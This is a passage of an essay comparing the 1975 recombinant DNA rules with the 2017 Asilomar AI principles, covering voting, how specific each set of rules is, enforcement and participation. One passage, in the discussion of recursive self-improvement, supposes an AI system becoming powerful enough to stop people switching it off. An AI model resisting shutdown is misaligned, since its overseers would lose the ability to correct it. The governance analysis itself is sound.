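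The organisers also had more freedom than their counterparts in 2017. The participants agreed that the committee would redraft the statement afterwards to reflect the votes, the discussion and any written comments. Berg (1975) was still redrafting it on 9 April, nearly six weeks after the conference. In a memo to the other organisers, he enclosed a reworked third section, which he called "the meat of the statement", and explained that two more sections were missing because Brenner's text had gone astray in the mail. Cohen's objection to voting without seeing the wording was therefore reasonable, but the biologists got their detailed rules partly because they trusted five people to write them.

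The committee could also make recommendations of its own. Berg had told the final session that it had to write two separate documents, a statement of whatever consensus existed and a report to the National Academy of Sciences. It would have had to report to the Academy even if the participants had split, and Grace notes that the organisers doubted until the end that there would be any consensus. The organisers left one section of the provisional statement, which had never come up for discussion, out of the published version, partly because it applied mainly to American institutions. But they thought a proposal for monitoring compliance would be useful, so they sent the Academy an outline of one themselves, as Berg and colleagues explain.

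The 2017 organisers gave themselves no comparable role. They had considerable influence over the drafts, but their published list contained only principles that 90 per cent would support. If seven of the organisers had favoured something stronger, they would have had to publish it separately.

### Agreement as the aim

A defender of the 2017 procedure could reply that the meeting was meant to produce wide agreement, so it is unfair to criticise the threshold for producing it. In early 2017 many researchers still found it slightly embarrassing to worry about advanced AI. According to Slate Star Codex, one of the best-received talks was about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then found out that the professor was hiding the same interest. People in that position need to learn that their colleagues also take the subject seriously, which does not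 require a detailed rule. A list with 90 per cent support shows this far more clearly than one that passed by a narrow majority.

This reply is largely right about what the principles were for. Selman said that the participants agreed much more about AI safety than they had in Puerto Rico two years before, and he called the progress dramatic. Weld is perhaps the best example in the reply's favour. He thought other problems were much more urgent than superintelligence, but he signed a document that treats catastrophic risk from AI as something to plan for. He probably would not have signed a stronger document, which would then have been less persuasive to other sceptics.

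Alexander admired this but also saw a weakness in it. He wrote that the conference had created common knowledge that everyone agreed on the value of the research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If people support a sentence for incompatible reasons, their agreement may help make a subject respectable, but no one can tell from it what they are prepared to do. Blue and Hogan add that the agreement was only among invited experts, and that such principles are harder to put into practice because they are ambiguous.

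The organisers could have pursued respectability and still recorded the disagreements, for example by publishing a second list of proposals that most participants supported but that fell short of 90 per cent, with the vote for each. Readers could then have told whether a stronger measure narrowly missed the threshold or had little support. But journalists might have reported a split among AI researchers, which would have undermined that respectability.

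Later meetings at Asilomar used quite different rules. At a 2025 summit for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference, participants drafted 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology, each of which needed endorsement from only 10 per cent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. With 150 voters, 15 would be enough. The pause clause in the invented example would pass easily, but so would a clause rejecting any pause, and readers would have to decide between them. In April 2026 another Asilomar conference, on AI in nuclear and biological security, used a procedure closer to that of Berg's committee. Its secretariat adopted the principles on the basis of discussions among more than 100 experts, according to Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing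 AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

This does not make the 90 per cent threshold the reason AI research did not pause in 2017, because a rule can only reject what someone proposes. The threshold may have discouraged people from proposing a pause that was clearly going to fail, but no participant is on record as having held back for that reason. Selman does not seem to have wanted to stop AI. Describing the world he hoped AI would bring, he told Conn that it was "not something we should stop" but something to embrace in a well-thought-out way. The choice of rule is better evidence of the organisers' intentions, since people who expect to settle a contested question do not usually let a tenth of the voters block the answer.

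Greene gave Conn a more ambitious defence of agreeing early. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would end up with the most powerful AI, so most people would happily say that it should benefit everyone, much as people might choose fair rules for a society before learning their own position in it. Once somebody held that power, they might feel differently. Greene wanted to establish the expectation before anyone had a strong selfish reason to ignore it.

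This is a good argument for acting in 2017, but it depends on principles clear enough that people can later tell when someone has broken one. Greene himself doubted that the principle on human control was clear enough. It says that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. He said it was "not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", because any decision a machine makes is in some sense one that a person has delegated to it.

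## What the 2017 principles require, compared with the 1975 rules

Joshua Greene asked what it would mean to violate the Human Control principle, and the same question applies to every rule from the two Asilomar meetings. A rule can be broken only if it is clear who has to act, what they have to do or avoid, and when. Other people also need some way to notice a breach. The 1975 statement is clear on most of these points for most experiments. Each of the 2017 principles on AI research leaves at least one of them open, though two of the drafts were stricter than anything in the final list.

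### Four levels of containment

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) begins with two principles about as broad as those of the AI researchers. The first is that scientists should make containment an essential part of designing an experiment, and the second is that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The next several pages explain how to match containment to risk.

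The 1975 rules defined four levels of containment, which combined laboratory precautions with limits on hosts and vectors. A host is the organism, usually a bacterium, in which scientists grow the recombinant DNA. A vector is the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA into the host.

| Level | Risk of the experiment | Laboratory | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | No special limits |
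| Low | The work creates new kinds of organism, but the evidence suggests that they will be treatable and not much more harmful than the host | Also no pipetting by mouth, no outsiders, and safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | The work may create an organism with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Also gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and negative pressure, which keeps air flowing into the room | Ones with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
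| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, showers on leaving, protective clothing, and treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that scientists can confine to the laboratory |

Berg and colleagues sorted experiments mainly by the source of the DNA. Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature usually needed only minimal containment. Combining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes required at least low-risk containment, and moderate or high if the bacteria caused disease or their DNA might make the host more dangerous. DNA from frogs, flies and other cold-blooded or simpler organisms could go into the safest available host in a low-risk laboratory, unless it made a product known to be dangerous. DNA from birds and mammals needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because it seemed more likely to contain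 hidden viruses that could infect people.

The same conditions applied to most work with animal viruses, including the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. The statement allowed that experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory with a suitably weakened host. Scientists were still developing such hosts, which the organisers expected "in the near future", so the experiment had to wait even though the statement had formally ended the moratorium.

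The 1975 rules barred three kinds of experiment at any level of containment then available. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, meaning Classes III, IV and V in a US government classification of disease agents. They were also not to clone DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. The 1974 list of deferred experiments had already included toxin genes, but the limit on volume was new.

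Responsibility fell on the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, who had to tell the staff about the possible hazards before an experiment began. Everyone working on the experiment needed training in containment and emergency procedures. A visitor could have spotted many breaches, such as a student pipetting by mouth in a low-risk laboratory or a forbidden culture in a 15-litre tank.

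The 1975 rules were still looser than the table suggests. For some experiments the organisers wrote "moderate or high", depending on how virulent the organism was, and investigators classified their own work. The statement set no penalties. The organisers only urged scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies produced their own codes, and containment wasn't mandatory until a funding agency made it a condition.

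### The three groups of principles

The Future of Life Institute arranged its 23 principles under three headings. The five under "Research Issues" cover the goal of creating beneficial intelligence, funding for research on beneficial use, exchange between researchers and policymakers, a cooperative research culture, and avoiding races between developers.

"Ethics and Values" is the largest group, with thirteen principles. Some cover AI safety, explanations for failures and for decisions in court, developers' responsibility, human values, privacy and liberty. The others cover sharing the benefits of AI, keeping people in control, protecting civic processes and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

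The last five principles, under "Longer-term Issues", concern assumptions about AI's limits, its importance, its risks, recursive self-improvement and the common good. Blue and Hogan criticise the 2017 process for concentrating on distant existential risks and playing down existing harms. This is a little unfair, because the middle group has more than twice as many principles as the longer-term one.

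Most of the principles describe a good outcome without naming anyone who has to bring it about. Only two give a duty to the people who build AI: designers and builders have a "responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral implications of their systems (Responsibility), and development teams should cooperate (Race Avoidance). Three principles use "must" (those on liberty and privacy, risks, and recursive self-improvement), nineteen others use "should", and the Responsibility principle uses neither.

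### Principles that could restrain research

Race Avoidance at least specifies both an actor and an action. Teams should "actively cooperate" so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. But the list contains no safety standards, and it is unclear what cooperating would involve. It could mean sharing test results or agreeing on a release date, for example. Susan Craw, an AI professor who supported the principle, said in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) that it would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The biologists had agreed to cooperate in a more concrete way, by making safer hosts and vectors freely available to all interested investigators.

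Under the Safety principle, an AI system should remain safe and secure for as long as it is in use, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". John Havens of IEEE thought "verifiably" was the critical word. He told Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, that even people who disagree about what is safe can go through a checklist together and ask about the missing items. The principle includes no checklist, and researchers were unsure what could go on one. Greene thought a mathematical proof of safety might be impossible, and that evidence that a good outcome was likely might not be enough if there was a small risk of catastrophe. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought formal proofs would be hard to extend to complex systems that learn their behaviour.

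The exemption "where applicable and feasible" is a serious weakness for research. If nobody knows how to verify a new kind of AI system, its developer does not have to verify it. The 1975 organisers instead required more caution when less was known. A scientist who cloned unknown fragments of mammal DNA had to keep them under stricter conditions until she had fully characterised them. Under the 2017 principle, developers should still build safe systems even if nobody can check them, but this duty covers a system's "operational lifetime", which most people would take to begin after the research is over.

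The AI Arms Race principle covers only lethal autonomous weapons, as Conn (2017) notes in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, so it does not address competition between AI companies. It is weaker than an open letter that the same institute published in 2015, which called for a ban on such weapons and which over 20,000 people signed. Under the 2017 principle, people should avoid an arms race, so a government could build the weapons and deny that it was racing, a loophole Dan Weld complained about. Bart Selman told Conn that whether the world can avoid such a race may be much harder to answer than whether it should. He thought the principle was mainly valuable for starting a discussion between countries.

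Capability Caution restricts only what researchers assume about how advanced AI can become, so a reckless experiment would not violate it. One supporter, Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, even took it as a reason for fewer restraints. He told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that he agreed with it because he didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be".

The Risks principle uses a stronger verb: risks from AI "must" receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Berg and colleagues also used "commensurate" in 1975, when they wrote that any scale of risks needed "a commensurate scale of containment", and they then supplied both scales. Because the AI researchers supplied neither, a developer could claim to have done enough after holding one meeting about risk.

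Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that the principle seemed "too vague", and offered a version with "more teeth". His version described machines that can learn and plan as well as people across many domains as an enormous accident risk if mishandled. It called for "extraordinary care" in developing them, and for enough trust between researchers that nobody felt pressure to rush. Although Soares ran an organisation devoted to this danger, even his version set no threshold, forbade no experiments and included no way to check compliance. This is fairly good evidence that researchers who wanted a stronger rule in 2017 did not know what to forbid.

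### The rule on recursive self-improvement

The Recursive Self-Improvement principle is the closest to a containment rule. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. As in the 1975 rules, the precaution applies because of a technical feature of the work.

The principle therefore has a loose trigger. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against earlier versions of itself improves quickly, so a strict reader might include it, although the participants probably did not have such programs in mind. The word "designed" also excludes a system that can improve itself without anyone having planned it.

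The principle requires strict measures but does not specify what they are or whether the researcher, the employer or a government should apply them. The measures could be anything from a second programmer reading the code to a computer with no outside connections. Unless both are specified, nobody could recognise a breach. The biologists' rules would have had the same problem if they had required only that hazardous cloning take place under strict containment.

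An earlier draft was more demanding. Steunebrink's slides for the workshop before the main conference, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), quoted several draft principles. Under one, people should do most of the work of designing AI systems. Any system that created or modified algorithms, including its own, had to do so in a way that "retains verifiable safety of the full new system". A developer who let a system rewrite itself with no means of verifying the result would clearly have broken this rule.

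Steunebrink's slides, dated 4 January, also include a newer version that is almost identical to the final text. It has "exponentially" where the final principle has "rapidly". The organisers had therefore dropped the verification requirement before the main conference opened, so the 90 per cent vote cannot have removed it. Responses to the pre-conference survey are the most likely reason, but the slides do not confirm this.

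Steunebrink, who worked at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, disliked the stricter draft for technical reasons. He called its approach "wrong and unsafe", and thought the newer version still missed the main problem of getting an AI system to understand how its actions could lead to ethical violations. He wanted self-modifications to be small, tentative and reversible, with developers judging them by experience rather than proof. He also thought developers had to finish teaching a system ethics before it became powerful enough to stop people from switching it off.

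Another draft in his slides, 11A, was close to a deferral. It would have barred anyone from creating an AI system with a "conceivable chance" of posing a global catastrophic or existential risk unless "credible disinterested expert analysis" showed that the risk was worth taking. The final list has no such condition. The draft went further than Hassabis's suggestion that leading developers might agree to wait, because it would have applied immediately and required developers to first get outside approval, based on analysis that anyone could have asked to see.

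The trigger in draft 11A depends too much on who interprets it. With enough imagination, a reader could find a conceivable chance of contributing to a catastrophe in almost any AI research, and the rule would then have stopped nearly all of it. A sceptic about superintelligence might have seen no such chance in any system of 2017, in which case the rule would have stopped almost nothing.

This draft is some evidence against the idea that AI researchers did not pause because they had nothing specific to pause, since it put a conditional ban in front of the participants. But its wording did not help them decide which systems to stop.

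### A cloning experiment and a training run

In the spring of 1975, a hypothetical biologist wants to cut mouse DNA into random fragments, join them to a plasmid and grow the result in a litre of *E. coli*. Because mice are mammals, the 1975 rules require her to use a moderate-risk laboratory and a host shown to have little ability to grow outside it. If she has only ordinary *E. coli*, she must wait. Once she has purified a fragment, established what it does and judged it non-toxic, she can clone it with existing vectors in a low-risk laboratory.

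Under the 1975 rules, she could have started in the low-risk laboratory if she had used frog DNA, but she could not have done the experiment at all with the gene for a toxin. If her bacteria made some other product that might harm people, animals or plants, she would have had to keep the culture to 10 litres or less.

In the summer of 2017, the head of an AI laboratory wants to train a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal values to fit examples. Training will take three weeks on 500 processors, ten times as much computing as his laboratory has ever used. He reads the 23 principles to find out whether his team may start and what precautions to take.

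Under the 2017 principles, a researcher building a neural network should aim to create beneficial intelligence, which he believes he is already doing. He should accompany his investment with funding for research on beneficial use, but the principles don't specify an amount. He should cooperate with other teams on safety standards, but the principles don't define those standards. He should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, which may make him nervous but doesn't require any specific precaution. He must plan for risks in proportion to their expected impact, which he has to estimate himself. The rule on self-improvement doesn't apply, because he hasn't designed the network to improve itself recursively.

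The 2017 principles do not specify whether a researcher training a neural network should disconnect the machines from the internet, test the network halfway through or tell anyone about the run. The guidance would be the same if the researcher used a hundred times more computing power, or trained the network to write software instead of translating sentences. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* did give laboratories a recognisable threshold. It called for a "public and verifiable" pause in training systems more powerful than the language model GPT-4.

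In 2017, it would not have been obvious what rule to write. Weld told Conn that the immediate risk depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, especially its power to act and the limits on its behaviour. He pointed out that an automated trading system at Knight Capital had lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's much more intelligent Go program, could not hurt anyone. A rule based on the size of training runs might have restricted AlphaGo but not the trading system.

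The biologists were also guessing, however. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and Grace concludes that the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The biologists used the source of the DNA as a rough guide to danger and expected to correct it later. The AI researchers could also have picked a rough guide, but they would first have had to agree on whether to worry about a system's intelligence, its autonomy or something else.

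### The case for broad wording

A precise rule for the AI of 2017, such as a limit of 500 processors, would soon have gone out of date, while "strict safety and control measures" can apply to whatever developers build next. Conn reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who supported the principles, called them "just a start" and "a work in progress". Roman Yampolskiy suspected that within a decade people would consider the conference as important as the one in 1975, but he did not think the principles offered settled solutions to most of the problems. He told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that they did "a great job of articulating important directions for future research".

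The wording has lasted partly because it commits nobody to anything specific. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving AI systems need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like". The 2017 principle left that question about as open.

To cope with rapid change, the biologists called their risk levels "interim assignments" that scientists would need to revise up or down, and they suggested annual workshops to reassess them. They also listed what they did not know, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and asked for research on it before anyone used the technique on a large scale. According to Grace, the guidelines that followed became less restrictive as evidence came in, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The 23 principles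 include no date or procedure for revising them.

The 1975 organisers combined broad principles with specific rules. Their two opening principles would suit almost any hazardous research, and they could change every level in the table without changing those principles. The AI researchers could in theory have done the same, publishing their principles with provisional precautions for the experiments of 2017. They would have had to accept that the precautions might soon look foolish, as some of the biologists' did.

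A better defence of the broad wording is that it covers a wider range of harms. Laboratory precautions would not stop a court from relying on a program that nobody could explain, nor would they spread the wealth from automation more widely. The biologists' rules did not cover such harms. Grace notes that one of the biologists' working groups recommended an international treaty against military uses of recombinant DNA, a subject the organisers had kept off the agenda.

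But a list can cover many subjects and still be precise about each one. Blue and Hogan point out that the Personal Privacy principle gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. This is a large gap in a principle whose supposed merit is its breadth.

One of the most precise of the 23 principles deals with courts. If an autonomous system has any involvement in a judicial decision, it should provide a satisfactory explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. This has a clear trigger, a fairly definite requirement and somebody to check compliance, so the participants could write something close to a usable rule and get 90 per cent of the vote for it. This may have been possible because it was easy in 2017 to picture a program advising a judge, and much harder to picture a dangerous training run. But the rule also placed very little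 burden on AI researchers, since most of the work would fall to courts and the companies that sell software to them.

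## Who took part and who could enforce the outcome

Even a precise rule does little unless the people it covers accept it or somebody can enforce it. The biologists of 1975 had both acceptance and enforcement. Many of those who voted for the containment rules ran laboratories the rules would cover, and within sixteen months the agency that funded much of the research had made such rules a condition of its grants. The AI researchers of 2017 published a list of principles and invited people to sign it.

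This contrast underlies the second explanation of why AI research did not pause, which is that Beneficial AI 2017 was a weaker form of self-governance. A researcher who stops work falls behind any rival who continues, so she will usually agree to stop only if she expects her rivals to stop too. The biologists had fairly good reasons to expect this, but AI developers had few. If that is right, identifying a dangerous experiment in 2017 would have changed little, because nobody could have enforced a halt.

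### How the 1975 rules acquired force

Berg chose the final guest list himself. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its guidelines, counts about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Most could put the rules into effect in their own laboratories.

Some scientists agreed to limit their research before the 1975 conference. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum pledging to give up plasmid experiments he was already doing, and he sent out hundreds of copies. After the conference, participants went home to explain the new restrictions to anxious colleagues, and many had to persuade their universities to provide safer laboratories.

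Research funders also came to Asilomar. NIH was the conference's main sponsor, and its grants supported molecular biologists across the United States and some in Europe. Its deputy director for science, DeWitt Stetten, attended, as did officials of the National Science Foundation, another federal funder.

The 1974 letter had asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, so the biologists had a body to report to before they agreed on their recommendations. The committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the organisers' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

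The committee then spent a year and a half of "intensive work" on full guidelines, Singer wrote in November 1976. Its template was a report by the conference's working group on plasmids, which had been too long and detailed for many participants to absorb at Asilomar. Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that, from that day, they governed research in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors.

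The advisory committee, which came to include lay members as well as scientists, oversaw the guidelines nationally, and each university that did the research had its own biosafety committee. A biologist who wanted to clone mouse DNA therefore had to satisfy a committee at her own university, whose members could easily visit her lab.

Researchers who broke the recombinant DNA guidelines could lose their funding. Under its current policy, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, NIH can suspend or end an award, or require its approval before work proceeds. In the case decided in the Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982), an NIH institute withheld $162,283 from a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, after finding violations of both the guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. The case shows that the threat was real,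 though it is an imperfect test of the guidelines because the human-subjects violation alone might have cost the researcher the grant.

Federal agencies awarded research grants mainly on the judgement of scientists in the same field, according to Fredrickson. A biologist who openly ignored the rules might therefore have their next application reviewed by a colleague who had voted for the rules.

### Gaps in the biologists' system

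The guidelines bound only those whom NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out. Private companies could legally ignore them, and so could scientists funded by other sources, including other federal agencies. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson persuaded President Gerald Ford to set up a committee of the agencies involved to agree on one set of rules. Members of Congress drafted and debated bills, but Grace found that no further federal regulations followed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, banned the research and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

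Companies followed the guidelines anyway. Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most academic laboratories, apparently because of social pressure and because they had more money for safety. Fear of lawsuits may also have helped. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin had explained how courts might hold scientists and their institutions liable if recombinant DNA hurt someone. His talk frightened the scientists, and companies with shareholders and products to sell would have had at least as much reason to worry.

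NIH also had mixed motives as an enforcer, because it wanted the research to go ahead. Fredrickson issued the guidelines before NIH had finished studying their environmental impact, because he thought letting the work proceed was most urgent. A funder this eager for a technology to advance may hesitate to punish the people developing it.

The 1974 moratorium is a more serious problem for the self-governance explanation, because biologists observed it without any of these committees or penalties behind it. NIH's power over grants helps explain why they followed the containment rules for years afterwards, but it can't explain why they paused.

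Several other things made the moratorium easier to obey. Berg's committee kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it, and nobody expected to wait long because a conference was already planned. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that the small size of the field also helped. He thought fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make a similar agreement harder to reach today. His suggestion fits AI well, but it is only a suspicion, and one moratorium in one small field is not much to generalise from.

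### Who was in the room in 2017

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls three main groups at a 2017 event at Asilomar, evidently this conference: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers such as himself, and futurists. Soon after he arrived, a young woman asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, would happen, a question he found abrupt.

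According to Conitzer, the academics disliked speculating about superintelligence. Unlike molecular biology, AI had gained a bad reputation because earlier researchers promised far more than they could deliver, so their successors preferred rigorous results to predictions. To support a pause based on the dangers of superintelligence, these academics would have had to publicly endorse the kind of forecast they had learned to avoid.

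Conitzer was recalling the meeting nine years later, and his three groups overlapped. Ray Kurzweil, for example, belonged to two of them. The division is still useful because each group would have given up something different in a pause. Academics and company researchers would have had to stop some of their own work. A futurist without a laboratory would have given up almost nothing, so a futurist's call for a pause would have been less persuasive than the one from Berg's committee, whose members were restricting their own research.

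In one respect, the 2017 participants had more power than the biologists. Berg could cancel only his own experiment and ask others to follow, while Demis Hassabis or Larry Page could have told a whole laboratory to stop. But an executive who did this would have risked losing the lead to another company. The biologists also competed with one another, but many of them depended on the same funder, which could impose the same conditions on all of them. Google and OpenAI had no common funder that could do this.

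The Future of Life Institute could have required its grant recipients to follow the principles, but these researchers were already working on making AI safe and beneficial, so they needed the pressure least.

### What a signature committed anyone to

The institute asked supporters of the principles only to add their names to a web page. Signatories did not have to report on their work or change it, and the institute did not set up a body to hear complaints.

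By August 2018 more than 3,800 people had signed the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The institute named Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among them, and said that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the list. These people signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature, for example, did not oblige DeepMind to do anything.

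According to a resolution that a California legislator proposed in June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed the principles by then. The total, 5,720, matches the one on the Future of Life Institute's page now, so either nobody has signed since mid-2023 or the institute has stopped adding names.

The resolution describes the 3,923 as "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The institute's page calls its non-researcher signatories "others", which is safer because they signed through a public web form.

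California first endorsed the principles in 2018, when both houses of the state legislature passed a resolution with no votes against it. In the resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), lawmakers express support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. They require action only from the Chief Clerk of the Assembly, who must send copies of the resolution to its author.

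The institute called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member behind the resolution, said it would help reinforce California's "competitive edge". In the same announcement, Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's work on AI policy, said the world needed new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". Kiley and Cussins supported the same text for nearly opposite reasons, as some participants at Asilomar had.

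The 2023 resolution was almost identical. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), describes the principles as "not legally binding" and lists no registered supporters or opponents, so no AI company had registered an objection.

The committee's analysis also lists related bills that would have created binding duties. One would have set up a state office to guide how public agencies use automated systems, and another would have regulated automated decision tools. The appropriations committees had held both back. Bills can stall for many reasons, including cost, but legislators found it easier to endorse the principles than to pass laws on the same subject.

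The biologists had written their rules under the threat of outside regulation. The AI researchers' principles placed no restrictions on anyone, and California's lawmakers praised the researchers for them.

### The critics' case

Blue and Hogan see more in this than weakness. They argue that the 2017 process served the people who ran it in three ways.

The Future of Life Institute could set the agenda. Blue and Hogan regard the institute as a promoter of longtermism, a movement that aims to protect people in the distant future from catastrophe. In their view, the talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, such as surveillance and discrimination by automated systems, and from the companies responsible. They add that solutions to these problems were already available. If they are right, there were specific uses of AI to stop in 2017, although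 most were products in use rather than experiments.

Blue and Hogan also object that the public had no part in choosing the topics or writing the principles, though it could read the list and watch talks afterwards. They name several prominent critics of AI who did not take part, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, and argue that the meeting left out the perspectives of the groups AI was already harming most.

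Their last criticism is that the process strengthened industry's control. They write that publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, while wealthy people and well-funded technology institutions coordinated the one in 2017, "all with vested financial interests in AI development". "All" is too strong, since their own list of the institute's founders includes two university physicists. But senior people from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had prominent places on the programme, and their employers had a great deal to gain from AI.

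Blue and Hogan support this charge by quoting a 2008 essay in *Nature*, in which Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible. Once corporate scientists began to dominate a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late".

By this standard, AI researchers were probably too late in 2017. According to Grace, Berg believed that people had lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once they saw its commercial prospects. Commercial science may be very hard to pause even when companies follow containment rules, because a safety rule requires equipment and causes some delay, whereas a pause may mean losing the product or a lead over a competitor. The companies' good record on the NIH guidelines therefore may not count against Berg's view.

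Public and commercial science were also less separate in 1975 than Blue and Hogan suggest. Fredrickson's list of participants includes scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle. Cohen and Boyer, both university scientists, later received the first biotechnology patent for their technique, as Blue and Hogan note. But company scientists were a small minority in 1975, and the industry that would have lost most from a long halt barely existed.

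### Less binding and less representative

People who call the 2017 meeting a weaker form of self-governance than the biologists' 1975 meeting may mean that its results bound fewer people, or that fewer kinds of people had a say in them. The criticisms about missing groups concern representation, and the 1975 meeting was not especially representative.

The 1975 conference was also by invitation only, and one man decided the final list. During the meeting, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signatories, who included molecular biologists, did not think that molecular biologists could regulate the research wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Grace reports complaints that the organisers had left out experts in health and the environment,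 and Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists.

The biologists had also kept human genetic alteration and biological weapons off their agenda. The AI meeting clearly covered a wider range of subjects and drew people from a wider range of professions.

The biologists did better in other respects. Five scientists came to their conference from the Soviet Union during the Cold War, whereas the AI researchers had few Russian or Chinese contacts. Berg thought inviting so many journalists had kept the biologists' conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". The 2017 meeting had a confidentiality rule.

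Blue and Hogan largely accept that the 1975 conference was unrepresentative, and they agree with critics who consider it a poor model for governing new technology. They argue that the AI researchers copied its limits on participation and made the procedure worse by giving industry a larger part. This criticism is reasonable, but it does not explain why the earlier procedure, which was also unrepresentative, included a pause.

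A more representative meeting in 2017 might not have paused AI research either. Blue and Hogan want regulators to have stronger powers to halt harmful applications, which is different from halting research. When the institute published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training, Gebru and three other critics of the industry denounced it as misleading and fear-mongering. If they had attended in 2017, they would probably have pushed for limits on AI products already in use, and a halt based on fear of superintelligence would have had even less chance of reaching 90 per cent support.

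The biologists' moratorium came from the eleven signatories of the 1974 letter, the least representative group involved. A small group of experts can evidently agree to stop something more easily than a large, varied one. That is uncomfortable for anyone who wants technology policy to be both cautious and democratic.

The 2017 meeting was much weaker on enforcement, because its results bound nobody. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the lasting legacy of the 1975 conference is its approach to scientific self-regulation, rather than any particular rule. But the biologists' rules lasted with the help of a government agency that could withdraw their funding, which the phrase "self-regulation" leaves out. An AI conference could imitate the 1975 meeting fairly easily, but it could not create a funder on which all its participants depended.

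The self-governance explanation is therefore more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. Companies that distrusted one another would have struggled to maintain an open-ended pause with no one checking on them. A narrow pause of seven months, like the biologists', might have needed little more than a few respected people willing to stop first. Several people at Beneficial AI 2017 were respected enough to do this, but they would have had to specify which experiment they would stop.

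## Whether AI in 2017 offered anything specific to pause

Someone who asks a whole field to pause has to name the activity to stop, point to a hazard that colleagues can recognise, and offer a condition for resuming, since few people will put down valuable work with no idea when they can pick it up again. Berg and his colleagues met all three requirements in their 1974 letter, though the last only loosely.

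If AI in January 2017 met none of these requirements, the participants' lack of power over their field hardly matters, because even a group that could have stopped any AI project would not have known which one to stop.

### AI research in January 2017

The most famous AI system at the time was AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to Slate Star Codex, it had since become much stronger and was winning with moves that human masters had dismissed centuries earlier. DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain AlphaGo's decisions to the company's own programmers. Researchers therefore already had a system whose reasoning they could not easily follow, but it only played Go.

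The systems that later caused the most alarm did not yet exist. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-1 a year later. Conitzer says deep learning had taken off by then, but "we were still before even GPT-1". The 2023 call for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have made no sense to the guests at Asilomar.

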